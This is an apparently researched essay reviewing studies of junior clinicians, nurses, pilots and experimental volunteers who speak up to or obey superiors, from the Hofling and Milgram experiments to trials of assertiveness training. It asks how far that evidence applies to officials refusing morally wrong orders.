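| Measure | Best challenge, scored for strength | Questioned the order and didn't cut: yes or no |
| Welcoming senior | Median 3.5 | 23 of 28 (82%) |
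| Unwelcoming senior | Median 3.0 | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| p-value | 0.06 | Below 0.001 |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. With 34 people, Friedman and colleagues' finding of "no significant effect" mostly means the study was too small to show whether there was one. The scores they report point in the expected direction, and at least three-quarters of the trainees with the open consultant matched or beat the median score of those with the strict one. The results are compatible with a modest benefit and with none.

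They are harder to reconcile with an effect as large as the one among the students. A rough calculation from the students' numbers puts the true gap between 30 and 75 percentage points, and the transfusion experiment also found no benefit from a friendlier team. So the experiments probably also differ in some real way.

The most likely explanation is what the seniors said. "Save questions for next time" is unfriendly, but it also forbids the behavior the researchers were measuring, whereas "Your opinion is important" permits it. If a consultant is warm but never mentions questions, the trainee has to guess whether the consultant would stay warm when contradicted.

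The students were also in an easier position. They had just learned a simple rule, and the surgeon told them to break it. The trainees had to weigh their own judgement of an unfolding emergency against that of someone with far more experience. The students could prevent the mistake by refusing to act, while an anaesthesia trainee may have to change what the consultant is doing.

The juniors' earlier experience may also matter. A medical student who has barely worked in a theatre may take the surgeon's word for how things are done there, but a resident has had years to learn otherwise, and a few minutes of friendliness from an actor probably can't undo that. The Canadian residents described the simulated theatre as steeply hierarchical, even though the researchers had designed half of the teams to be flat. If those teams didn't feel flat to the residents, we can learn little from the experiment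 about how residents would behave in a team that did.

Actors in simulations may also not be frightening enough. In the simulation in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing doctors tended to come across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the staff running it wondered whether the actors' mildness had made them easier to challenge. An experiment that compares a pleasant senior with a slightly brusque one will tend to find that manner doesn't matter much.

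The experiment with students had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the nearly threefold difference in speaking up came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Perhaps most students speak up unless a surgeon tells them to be quiet, in which case the lesson is to avoid silencing people. Or perhaps few do unless invited, and surgeons need to ask them to speak up as well as be civil.

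### The same behaviour, a different rank

A senior's rank seems to matter even when the senior isn't saying anything discouraging. *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy's American Medical Association article, describes a study of residents who see a colleague behaving unprofessionally, for instance by texting through a ward round. They were much less likely to speak up if the colleague was an attending than if it was a nurse or another resident. This suggests that these residents often know what to say but decide whether to say it based on the colleague's rank. First officers show the same pattern when they defer to the captain but are assertive with anyone more junior.

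The 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) felt torn between the supervisor's right to the final decision and their own duty to the patient. Their decision to speak up depended partly on how approachable the supervisor was, how much they themselves knew, how great the risk was and how good the evidence was. Most of these considerations are sensible, since a resident with strong evidence of a large risk probably should speak up more often than one with weak evidence of a small risk. But a supervisor's approachability has no bearing on whether the supervisor is wrong.

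*Get Over It*, a study at McGill University, tested how surgical residents respond when a colleague harasses someone. The researchers added a harassment scenario to a practical exam and analysed the responses of 28 residents. Passive responses were the most common, particularly to the harassment itself. Residents often delayed stepping in, or reassured the victim instead of confronting the harasser.

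Harassment differs from a medical error because the harasser doesn't need anyone to point out a missed fact. The exam setting could also have made residents either braver or more cautious. But reassuring the victim resembles what Bromiley's nurses did when they booked a bed and fetched instruments. In both cases, people saw a problem and found a way to help without confronting the person causing it.

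### A doctor on the telephone

The best-known experiment on medical obedience took place on real hospital wards, with nurses who didn't know they were being studied. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man phone 22 nurses, one at a time, and introduce himself as a doctor they had never met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and the capsules were harmless, but the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by phone.

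Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set off to give the drug before an observer stopped them. Hofling's team had also described the situation to 12 other qualified nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would do. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug. The behaviour differed sharply from these predictions, though the people who made the predictions weren't the ones who took the calls.

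Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* suggests that the 21 nurses who followed the doctor's order did not knowingly do something dangerous. Only about half of them noticed that the dose was too high, and they assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The rest failed at the first step, noticing the mistake, so they had nothing to challenge. Those who did notice failed at the second step, where a junior has to doubt that the senior knows best.

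That assumption differs from the Canadian residents' excuses. Better information could correct a nurse who thinks "he must know it's safe," because the nurse is mistaken about the drug. It might not stop a resident who thinks "it's not my decision" from giving the blood.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. The caller again ordered an overdose by telephone, but this time used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew. The drug was Valium, which they also knew well, and they were free to talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards.

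Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18, even in samples this small. But Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies. Using a real doctor's name is the least likely explanation, because an order from a known doctor ought to carry more weight than one from a stranger. It might still have contributed a little to the drop by giving the nurses somebody to call back.

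The chance to consult colleagues is a better candidate. It would help a nurse who already has doubts, since a colleague can confirm that the dose looks wrong and make refusing less lonely. It would help less if the nurse hasn't noticed a problem and so has no reason to ask.

The familiar drug could have helped both kinds of nurse. Someone who gives Valium every week will notice an excessive dose without studying the label, and will find it harder to believe that the doctor knows something special about the drug. Simply Psychology adds that nurses who knew the drug could explain what an overdose would do to the patient, which gave them a reason to state. Familiarity was therefore probably the more important change, with colleagues helping to turn doubt into refusal. Confirming this would require a study that varied the two separately, giving some nurses a familiar drug and nobody to ask, and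 others an unfamiliar drug and colleagues to consult.

Nurses don't always stop a mistake, even when they recognise it and can talk to each other. Bromiley's nurses could see that she was starved of oxygen, but they had to get three consultants to change what they were doing, whereas a nurse holding the Valium could prevent the overdose by not giving it.

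## Does training in graded assertiveness change what juniors do?

Courses in graded assertiveness give juniors scripts, so that someone in the position of Elaine Bromiley's nurses has something else to say after the doctors ignore the first remark. People who take these courses often report feeling more able to speak up, but results from trials are mixed on whether they do.

### Three scripts for one emergency

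Suppose an anaesthetist is making a third attempt to get a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. The patient's blood oxygen is at 88% and falling. The respiratory therapist assisting him thinks he should stop and "bag" the patient, which means squeezing a bag to push oxygen in through a face mask.

PACE, a script from aviation, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action.

1. Probe. The therapist asks a question to find out whether the anaesthetist has seen the problem. "She's at 88%. Would you like to start bagging?" He says he's nearly in.
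2. Alert. She says what will happen if he carries on. "She's at 80% now. If we keep trying, she could have brain damage." He doesn't answer.
3. Challenge. She tells him to stop. "Take the tube out now and let me bag her." He wants one more try.
4. Emergency action. She calls for help, puts the mask on the patient's face and starts squeezing the bag.

CUS is shorter and easier to remember under stress. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches staff to state a concern, say why they are uncomfortable, and then call the problem a safety issue. The therapist would say, "I'm concerned that she's at 88%." If that failed, she would say, "I'm uncomfortable with another attempt while she's dropping," and finally, "This is a safety issue. She isn't getting oxygen." If the anaesthetist still didn't acknowledge the problem, the therapist would notify a supervisor.

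A junior can say all three CUS sentences without telling the senior clinician to stop, and so without quite making a challenge. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* page has the speaker finish by saying that the work has to stop, and recommends that everyone in the hospital learn the key words. An anaesthetist who hasn't learned them might hear "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the therapist's feelings.

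The two-challenge rule sets how many times to raise a concern before taking further action. The therapist says, "We should stop and bag her," and repeats it if the anaesthetist ignores her. If that fails too, AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* directs her to go to a supervisor, then further up the chain of command, and she should tell the whole team she has done so. The anaesthetist must acknowledge her concern. Anyone on the team may also "stop the line", halting the procedure until the team resolves a serious safety problem. In the cockpit version, a pilot who gets no proper response to two challenges takes the controls.

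Other scripts use similar steps. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) lists one called ARCC, in which the junior asks a question, requests a change, states a concern and then uses the chain of command. The scripts differ most importantly in their last step. Phoning a supervisor may be quick enough for a doubtful prescription, but a patient with an oxygen saturation of 80% needs someone in the room to act.

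### Hearing about assertiveness and practising it

Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (1996), in *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, tested whether explaining assertiveness in a lecture is enough to change behaviour. In an experiment with 60 college students, some received training aimed at their attitudes and others were trained in the skill itself. Both kinds of training made the students more favourable to assertiveness in a team, but only training with practice and feedback changed how they behaved.

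That result is useful because lectures are much cheaper. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues point out that organisations often give the training to people who aren't training specialists and are uncomfortable running role-plays. But their broad measure of assertiveness included offering solutions and asking a teammate for help, and a student could improve at both without contradicting a superior.

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule*, addressed the problem of rank more directly. They put anaesthesia residents through a simulated case, taught them the rule in the debriefing, and then gave them another case. The residents were better at challenging senior doctors in the second case. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from having already done the first case.

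*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reports a later trial with a better comparison. Some anaesthesia residents learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision, while others received only general teamwork training. In a simulated emergency, the first group did better. Since both groups had training, the advantage probably came from what the first group was taught, and not just from the attention or the reminder that teamwork matters.

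Training in speaking up failed most clearly with anaesthetists who had qualified years earlier. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes a randomised experiment during a compulsory course for practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem that the participant ought to raise. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how participants responded to any of the three.

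A trial with about 35 people in each group can reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from one-third to two-thirds in the share of people who speak up. So the workshop may have helped a little. But hospitals would like a compulsory course to do more than that, especially when people are tested during the same course that teaches them.

The participants in Boston were fully qualified specialists dealing with colleagues, so fear of a superior can't fully explain their silence. Raemer and colleagues analysed the debriefings and found that uncertainty about the issue, respect for experience and the expected repercussions were among the most common obstacles. Participants also said that having a script was one of the things that helped them most, but the half who had just had a chance to learn one in the workshop spoke up no more than the others.

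### Canadian students, two weeks and six months later

Most trials test people once, soon after the course. Violato, Stefura and colleagues (2024), in *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, tested respiratory therapy students in Alberta twice. All had classroom teaching that included CUS. About half, chosen at random, also played a computer simulation in which they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly. They could play it as often as they liked.

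Two weeks later, each student walked in on an anaesthetist struggling with a breathing tube. The anaesthetist ignored the first challenge. After the second, he told the student that he was ultimately responsible for what happened and needed to get the tube in. Students succeeded only if they made three explicit, direct challenges.

Six months after the computer simulation, the students still in the study faced a different problem, in which a doctor putting a line into an artery broke sterility three times, each more obviously than the last. He used unclean gloves, then put the line on a pad that wasn't sterile, then dropped it in a garbage can and took it out to use. He politely brushed off the first two challenges and gave in to the third.

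| Students who challenged successfully | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| With computer simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Without it | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Southern Alberta school | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Northern Alberta school | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

The computer simulation had no significant effect at either time, but the trial was small. The two-week results are compatible with anything from the simulation lowering the success rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 32.

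The game may have taught students the CUS phrases. According to *Analysis Methods, Preprocessing, and Results*, the trial's supplement, 17 of 22 students who had played it used at least part of CUS in the first test, compared with 13 of 26 who hadn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Students who challenged successfully used CUS much more often than the others, but this doesn't show that CUS helped them succeed, because a student determined to object has more occasions to use the phrases. At six months, only 3 of 34 students used any of them. Some may have forgotten the phrases, and others may have thought them too dramatic for an error like using the wrong gloves.

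An earlier trial of virtual simulation, *Integrating Virtual Simulation with Course Curriculum to Improve Patient Advocacy*, found a benefit one month after the teaching, with 34 students and a p-value of 0.04. Results like that often fail to replicate even when the effect is real, so the two trials conflict less than they seem to.

The difference between the schools was much larger than the difference between the groups. The researchers asked why and learned that one instructor in the southern school championed speaking up and practised it with students from the start of the programme, while the northern school had no such instructor. Violato and colleagues think that regular mentoring may be what works. They are right to call this anecdotal, since they found the explanation after seeing the results and students were not randomly assigned to schools. Some of the southern students also took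 the second test in pairs, which may have made them braver. A 35-point gap is still large enough to justify a proper trial.

The overall success rate fell from the first test to the second. Nine students went from success to failure, and three went from failure to success. The paper reports the fall as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but the statistical test it names gives about 0.08 for those counts. The second test may also have been harder, since a patient running out of oxygen is more alarming than a dirty glove.

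It was certainly harder to notice what was wrong. Only five of the 34 students identified the gloves as a problem and six the pad, while 15 identified the garbage can. Some looked straight at the doctor as he broke the rules, or even helped him. In the debriefing, almost all of them knew why his actions were unsafe but insisted that they hadn't noticed him doing anything wrong. It is more comfortable to tell an instructor this than to admit being afraid to speak up, but the researchers, who watched the videos, thought the students really hadn't noticed. If so, a script for speaking up wouldn't have helped them.

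### Why some courses seem to work

Practice is the best-supported explanation. It made the difference in the 1996 experiment, and a mentor who keeps bringing students back to the subject gives them a lot of it. But kinds of practice vary, and choosing CUS phrases on a computer is probably only slight preparation for saying them to an irritated anaesthetist.

The delay before testing doesn't fully explain why some trials found a benefit and others didn't. The Boston anaesthetists were tested during the same course as their workshop and showed no benefit, while participants in the successful virtual simulation trial were tested a month later. Skills probably do fade, and the near-disappearance of CUS after six months fits that, but fading can't explain the Boston result.

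Trainees may be easier to change than established staff. The residents in both anaesthesia trials improved, but the specialists in Boston didn't. Residents have had less time to form habits, and they expect someone to correct them. But the trials differed in many other ways, including who needed challenging, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Whether a course appears to work depends heavily on how researchers measure success. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes two courses built around videos of senior staff. In one, senior staff told nurses that they expected and supported speaking up, and the nurses then made action plans. This course improved survey scores and the nurses' own lists of what they had done. In the other, attending physicians talked about difficult moments from their time as interns. Interns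 who took this course had better attitudes to speaking up to seniors, and it too would have looked successful if nobody had observed them. But their behaviour in exercises with actors playing patients didn't improve significantly.

Many studies rely only on questionnaires. Omura, Levett‐Jones and Stone (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of an assertiveness communication training programme*, asked Japanese nursing students about their assertiveness and their intention to speak up, and compared those who had attended workshops with those who hadn't yet. Students who have just attended an assertiveness workshop know which answers their teachers hope for. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which interns or residents changed their behaviour, and three in which more participants merely felt able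 to speak up.

### The balance of evidence in 2026

Pooled results are more encouraging than the Boston and Alberta trials. Across nine studies with 804 nurses and nursing students, assertiveness training improved speaking-up behaviour by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.03). At that effect size, a randomly chosen trained participant would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about two times in three, compared with one time in two if training had no effect. The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a very large one.

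Other reviewers are more doubtful. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) began their review of programmes for nurses by noting that there was little evidence that training changes behaviour or makes patients safer. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, analysed 34 studies and concluded that no single approach suits every workplace. They traced success and failure largely to hierarchy, relations between professions, culture, and whether staff felt safe, most of which a course for juniors does little to change.

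Recent programmes have moved the practice into virtual reality. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) describes 200 minutes of training for novice nurses, including CUS, the two-challenge rule and four scenarios with debriefings. This allows far more practice than a 50-minute workshop. But the study had only 36 nurses and didn't assign them at random, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

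Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, describe the gains from training across several systematic reviews as "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain". They interviewed 17 health professionals in Dubai, some of whom, mostly residents, saw raising a concern as a threat to their professional survival. Someone in that position may reasonably stay silent even when they know exactly what to say.

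Training that includes practice probably makes trainees somewhat more likely to challenge a senior in a simulation, at least for a while. There is much less reason to believe the effect lasts for years or carries over to the care of real patients. The Alberta trial followed its students for an unusually long time, but lost about a third of them within six months.

Simulations may also make juniors look more assertive than they are at work. The Alberta students knew that the study was meant to improve speaking up, so seeing a doctor take a line out of the garbage gave them a fairly strong clue that they should object. They also knew that objecting wouldn't affect a reference from a real anaesthetist. The simulations can't show whether a challenge saves anyone, because the researchers decide in advance when the doctor gives in.

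### A superior who wants the error caught

The official versions of these scripts are worded to avoid threatening anyone's position. AHRQ's *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* calls for statements that are "respectful and supportive of authority", and the American Hospital Association recommends CUS for pointing out a problem without challenging the other person's authority. This is sensible when the anaesthetist has lost track of time and would welcome the reminder. Even then, a safety concern can be mistaken for a challenge to authority. *The ideal-reality gap* (2026), a study of nurse managers, warns that managers who make this mistake may discourage nurses from raising the next concern.

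The scripts help much less when the superior already knows the facts and wants to go ahead. A first officer whose flight is carrying a prisoner to be tortured can tell the captain that he is concerned and then that he is uncomfortable, and the captain can sincerely acknowledge both and still go ahead. If the first officer follows the two-challenge rule up the chain of command, he reaches the airline, which wants the flight to leave. Only the last step of PACE, in which the junior acts without agreement, still works, and it is meant to stop an imminent accident.

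None of the training trials described here measured whether people refuse a firm order. The first Alberta test came fairly close, because 37 of 50 students kept objecting after the anaesthetist had claimed responsibility for the outcome. Their persistence is impressive, given how many of the Canadian residents in the blood transfusion experiment had taken comfort in the attending's responsibility. But the anaesthetist was holding the tube, so the students were objecting to his actions, and nobody counted whether they would refuse to do something themselves. In the second test, four students from the southern school gently put their hands on the doctor's hands or arms to stop him, which goes beyond any of the phrases in CUS.

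*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* tested an intervention aimed at obedience itself. Some of the 60 students wrote about the harm that could come to a patient if they followed incorrect instructions, and what they would do to prevent it. The others wrote about a neutral topic, such as a favourite summer vacation. The researchers hoped that students who had described themselves as people who speak up would then want to do so. They hid the purpose of the exercise, so the students had less reason to speak up just to please them. The writing had no significant effect on what students did when a senior anaesthetist persisted with a dangerous procedure, which was again a mistake that any competent doctor would want to avoid.

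Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) also staged a wrong order. While each of 48 teams treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat, an actor playing a senior physician walked in and ordered the wrong dose of a drug, delivered in the wrong way. The researchers scored how the teams challenged him. A real physician would presumably withdraw that order on seeing the correct dose. To test refusal, the actor would have to agree with every fact in the team's objection and repeat the order anyway, and the researchers would have to count who still declined to carry it out.

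## Does evidence from cockpits carry over to refusing an order on moral or political grounds?

Nearly all the research on juniors who speak up is about seniors who have made a mistake. An approver who objects to a bombing or a detention may face a superior who has made no mistake and wants it done. We can still learn something about that approver from pilots if rank is the main reason pilots stay silent, since the approver also has a superior. We can learn much less if pilots' behaviour depends on knowing they would be in the crash.

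The argument against using the cockpit evidence has three premises:

1. A first officer who stays silent may die. An approver who stays silent goes home at the end of the shift.
2. The captain wants to hear about the error. A superior who has ordered wrongful force wants the order carried out.
3. Airlines train first officers to challenge captains and at least try to protect those who do. A military or government hierarchy may punish a refusal.

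If all three premises are true, a cockpit is one of the easier places to contradict a superior, and approvers will do so less often and less successfully than cockpit crews. But the argument can still hold if one premise is false. The first and third are about whether a junior objects at all, while the second is mainly about whether objecting works.

### Who gets hurt, and who finds out

The table compares cockpits and operating theatres with two places where approvers work, strike cells and enforcement offices. A strike cell is a small team that chooses and approves targets for air strikes. An enforcement office is a workplace, such as a migration or benefits agency, where caseworkers sign off on detentions or penalties. Both vary a lot, so the table describes typical cases.

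| | Cockpit | Operating theatre | Strike cell | Enforcement office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Everyone aboard, including the junior | The patient | People at or near the target | The person detained or penalised |
| Is the goal shared? | Almost always | Usually | On hitting the intended target, yes; on whether to strike, perhaps not | On getting the right person, yes; on whether to act, perhaps not |
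| How soon does an error show? | Often within minutes | Minutes to days | Days or months, or never | Weeks or months, or never |
| What does a challenge cost? | An awkward trip, perhaps a bad review | A strained relationship, perhaps a career | Possibly standing, promotion or a disciplinary charge | Possibly a poor appraisal or the job |
| Can someone else do the task? | No spare pilot, but the captain can do much of it alone | Often, if the junior is only assisting | Usually | Usually |

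The third row is easy to overlook. A captain who doubts a first officer's warning can often check an instrument. But if a caseworker approves detaining a man who would never have absconded, nothing reveals the mistake, because he can't abscond while detained.

If people spoke up mainly because they were in danger themselves, operating theatre staff should speak up much less than pilots. The review of 48 publications in Noort's thesis found no association between how much people spoke up and whether a study took place in healthcare. This is only weak evidence against personal danger being the main reason, since fewer than half of the studies gave a usable figure and some of the settings outside healthcare weren't dangerous to the speaker.

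### What the 44% figure counts

The best argument for the first premise comes from a study of cockpit recordings by Noort and colleagues. They reason that dread moves people more than a calm estimate of risk does, and that even a calm person should prefer an awkward moment to death. They therefore expected crews facing a fatal accident to speak up more than people in earlier research, who had raised about 44% of their concerns. Someone spoke up in 170 of the 172 accidents, so mortal danger appears to more than double the rate.

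But the 44% is an average across 24 studies, weighted by size, and some of those studies only asked people how far they agreed with statements about speaking up, without counting any concerns. Noort converted these answers to percentages by their position on the scale, so an average of 4.5 out of 5 became 87.5%. By the same formula, a group whose average answer was "neither agree nor disagree" would have a rate of 50%.

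The accident figure, by contrast, is the share of flights on which any member of the crew raised at least one hazard. This difference matters because the same person can count as speaking up by one measure and as silent by the other. In a survey of rehabilitation staff, *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, 83% had voiced a concern at least once over four weeks and 41% had kept one to themselves at least once, so roughly a quarter or more must have done both.

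Noort and colleagues report a statistical test against the 44%. They describe it in a footnote as a test of the average proportion of safety voice in the transcripts, but that proportion was about 14% of speaking turns. The test statistic they print matches a comparison of 44% with the 99% of accidents in which someone spoke. The test therefore compares a rough share of concerns with a share of accidents, and the tiny p-value doesn't make the two comparable.

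The 44% may also overstate what people really do, because most of this research relies on self-reports. The review also left out studies that were primarily about ethics or law, which matters more for approvers because it would have excluded much of the research closest to a moral refusal. Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood's later review of 86 studies suggests that researchers still haven't settled how to define and measure safety voice.

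### When the danger is your own

A better test would put some people in danger, put others beside someone in danger, and compare how often they speak up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) ran such a test in *Walking the Plank*, using a pine plank. They told 129 participants that the study was about creativity. Each participant thought of uses for the plank and then tried out ideas supposedly left by the previous participant, including laying it across two chairs as a bench. Some participants had read that the plank could carry at most 45 kg, and a broken plank lay in the room. The plank in use could in fact hold at least 125 kg. The research assistant then either prepared to sit on the bench or asked the participant to.

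Of those who had read the warning, 40% objected, compared with 20% of the others. Who was going to sit on the plank made no significant difference to whether people objected.

This is the most direct evidence against the first premise, but it isn't very strong. Only 62 people received the warning, so if about half of them were assigned to sit on the plank themselves, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Falling off a low bench is also much less dangerous than flying into a mountain. And some of the participants who had to sit protected themselves without contradicting anyone, by quietly keeping their weight on their feet, which an approver can't do for a stranger.

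An older experiment comes closer to testing whether people refuse an order. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter instruct volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In *Obedience under Conditions Demanding Self-Immolation*, Martin, Lobb and colleagues (1976) had volunteers risk harm to themselves instead. They asked 42 boys at a secondary school to take part in an experiment in which they might lose up to half their hearing, and 39 agreed. Each boy worked a fake sound generator that displayed the danger level, and the researchers recorded how high he was prepared to set it. The results closely resembled Milgram's.

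If danger to oneself made people much more willing to disobey, the boys should have stopped much sooner than Milgram's volunteers. But nobody randomly assigned people from the same group to risk either their own hearing or someone else's. The boys may also have reasonably assumed that their school wouldn't let a visitor deafen them.

Martin and colleagues think people accept authority when reaching a worthwhile goal requires unpleasant steps, whether they or others suffer. If so, an approver who believes in the war or the border policy may go along with a distressing order for much the same reason as the boys in the study did.

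People in danger don't reliably raise the alarm, even when no superior is involved. *Create a workplace where everyone feels comfortable speaking up* (strategy+business) describes an experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke were far less likely to report it if other people were there.

### Are cockpit rates a ceiling?

Some people would conclude, more pessimistically, that approvers will challenge orders at most as often as first officers challenge captains. They would argue that if pilots keep quiet when their own lives are at stake, people who are in no danger will surely keep quiet at least as often.

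This argument depends on its first premise. If danger to oneself makes little difference, as the evidence from the plank and the sound generator weakly suggests, the argument gives us no reason to expect approvers to do worse than pilots. It also assumes that pilots who stay silent know they are about to die, which is often false.

*The Social Engineering Solution to Preventing the Murder in the Milgram Experiment* (Tarnow, 2008) describes the crash of Northwest Airlink flight 5719 in December 1993. The first officer was a beginner, the captain was intimidating, and the aircraft was too high and too close to the airport to land. The first officer's only attempt at a challenge was to ask, "you just gonna stay up here as long as you can?" The captain said yes. Around the time the aircraft began to scrape the trees, the first officer was clicking his microphone to turn on the airport lights,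 as the captain had asked, so he probably didn't realize they were about to crash.

*Walking the Plank* also suggests that recognizing a danger does little to make people speak up unless it worries them. Among participants in the first experiment who had read the warning, 42% of those who thought the plank would break spoke up, as did 33% of those who thought it would hold, a difference too small to mean much in a sample that size. In the second experiment, 43% of participants who later said they had felt concerned had spoken up, compared with 20% of the rest, though some may have inferred from their own silence that they weren't concerned. An approver watching a family on a video feed could feel more alarm than a first officer whose plane is a little high on an approach, while an approver looking at a risk score could feel none.

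### The captain would have pulled up

Tarnow considers obedience excessive when people carry out erroneous orders, and gives both the first officer on flight 5719 and Milgram's volunteers as examples. In an earlier article, Tarnow estimated that better monitoring and challenging by first officers might prevent up to 20% of aircraft accidents.

A first officer who defers to a captain and a volunteer who defers to a scientist may well feel much the same, but their superiors are in different positions. The captain of flight 5719 would have pulled up at once if he had understood that he was about to hit trees. Milgram's experimenter already knew that the stranger was supposed to be in pain, and wanted the volunteer to continue. The first officer might therefore have saved the aircraft by speaking more bluntly, but a volunteer who objected bluntly would still have had to stop giving shocks.

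The second premise is therefore the strongest, although it doesn't apply to everything an approver might say. A commander who wants to bomb an ammunition store doesn't want to bomb the bakery next door, so an approver who says "that's the bakery" is in much the same position as a first officer pointing out a mountain. But an approver who says "there are families living above the ammunition" may be telling the commander something he has already taken into account.

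The third premise is only partly true. Noort notes that the law sometimes requires people to raise safety concerns and protects those who do, but fear of punishment was still among the main reasons aircrew gave for staying silent. In *A 360‐Degree View of Unprofessional Behaviours Between Nurses*, 39% of nurses also thought that reporting unprofessional behaviour would probably harm their careers.

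A refusal is also easier to notice than a warning. Tarnow points out that people who obey too much don't stand out, whereas a dissenter is easy to identify and penalise. A first officer can quietly raise a doubt that only the captain hears, but an approver who refuses leaves an unsigned form that others can see.

### Reasons for more optimism about approvers

A moral wrong can be easier to recognize than a technical mistake. A first officer has good reason to defer to a more experienced captain about a landing approach. But if he learns that their passenger is a prisoner being taken to be tortured, he doesn't need more flying experience to see that this is wrong.

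Being sure of one's moral judgment helps less when the question depends on facts. Whether a strike is wrong may turn on how many people are in the building and how good the intelligence is, and the superior may know more about both. Being sure that an order is wrong also doesn't make it comfortable to say so. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, 70% of trainees surveyed said colleagues encouraged them to speak up about patient safety, but only 57% said the same about unprofessional behaviour. Telling someone that they have misread a scan is probably less insulting than telling them that they are behaving badly.

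Physical courage and the courage to contradict someone also seem to be different. A soldier might run through gunfire to rescue a stranger and still not tell a major that he is misreading the map. In the third plank experiment, where the assistant was going to walk across the plank, about half of the participants who felt concerned said nothing. Compared with those who spoke up, they were more worried about looking like troublemakers or offending the assistant.

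If the main difficulty is contradicting an expert, approvers may have one advantage over first officers. A first officer who calls for a go-around is telling the captain that his flying is wrong, whereas an approver can accept the analysts' account of the target and still refuse to sign. But the superior may hear the refusal as an accusation of wrongdoing, which could be worse than being contradicted.

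### What to borrow from the cockpit

Deference probably carries over, because it also appears in people who are in no danger themselves. Nurses and anaesthesia residents defer to senior doctors much as first officers defer to captains. Softened wording should carry over for the same reason. The nurse who offered Elaine Bromiley's doctors the instruments for opening her windpipe was hinting, and someone whose approval is needed for an order might hint by asking whether anyone has rechecked the source. Commanders will also dismiss some objections, probably more often than captains do, because a commander may disagree with the objection, whereas a captain who ignores a warning is usually busy or mistaken.

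The rates don't carry over, because neither the 44% nor the 99% is a rate of refusal.

Gains from training are also unlikely to carry over to refusal. The trials tested whether juniors would correct a mistake. In the nurses' survey, 78% said they had the skills to speak up about unprofessional behaviour, but only 54% were comfortable doing it. Another course in what to say won't do much to close that gap. Training could still help an approver who suspects that the software has picked the bakery by mistake, since the commander would want to know.

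## Do people who say they would refuse actually refuse?

An army can easily ask its soldiers whether they would refuse a wrongful order, but their answers measure only stated willingness, or what they say they would do. Charles Hofling's experiment with nurses shows the risk of relying on such answers. Most of the nurses who were only told about his telephone order to give a drug said they would refuse, but nearly all of those who took the call set off to give it. Stanley Milgram had already made the best-known comparison of this kind, using a fake shock machine, and psychologists have since made similar ones with students.

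### What people expected of Milgram's volunteers

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) tested 40 men from around New Haven who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale. Each man drew lots with an actor posing as another volunteer to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the actor always became the learner. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts and labeled from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond. For each wrong answer, the teacher was told to give the learner a shock one switch higher than the last.

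At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher objected, the experimenter had four standard replies, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused could leave, and he kept his $4.50 whatever he did.

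Milgram described his obedience experiment to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and jobs would behave. On average they predicted that about one would go to 450 volts, the maximum, and the most pessimistic student predicted three. A group of psychiatrists also predicted fewer than 1%, according to the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it," but continued to the last switch.

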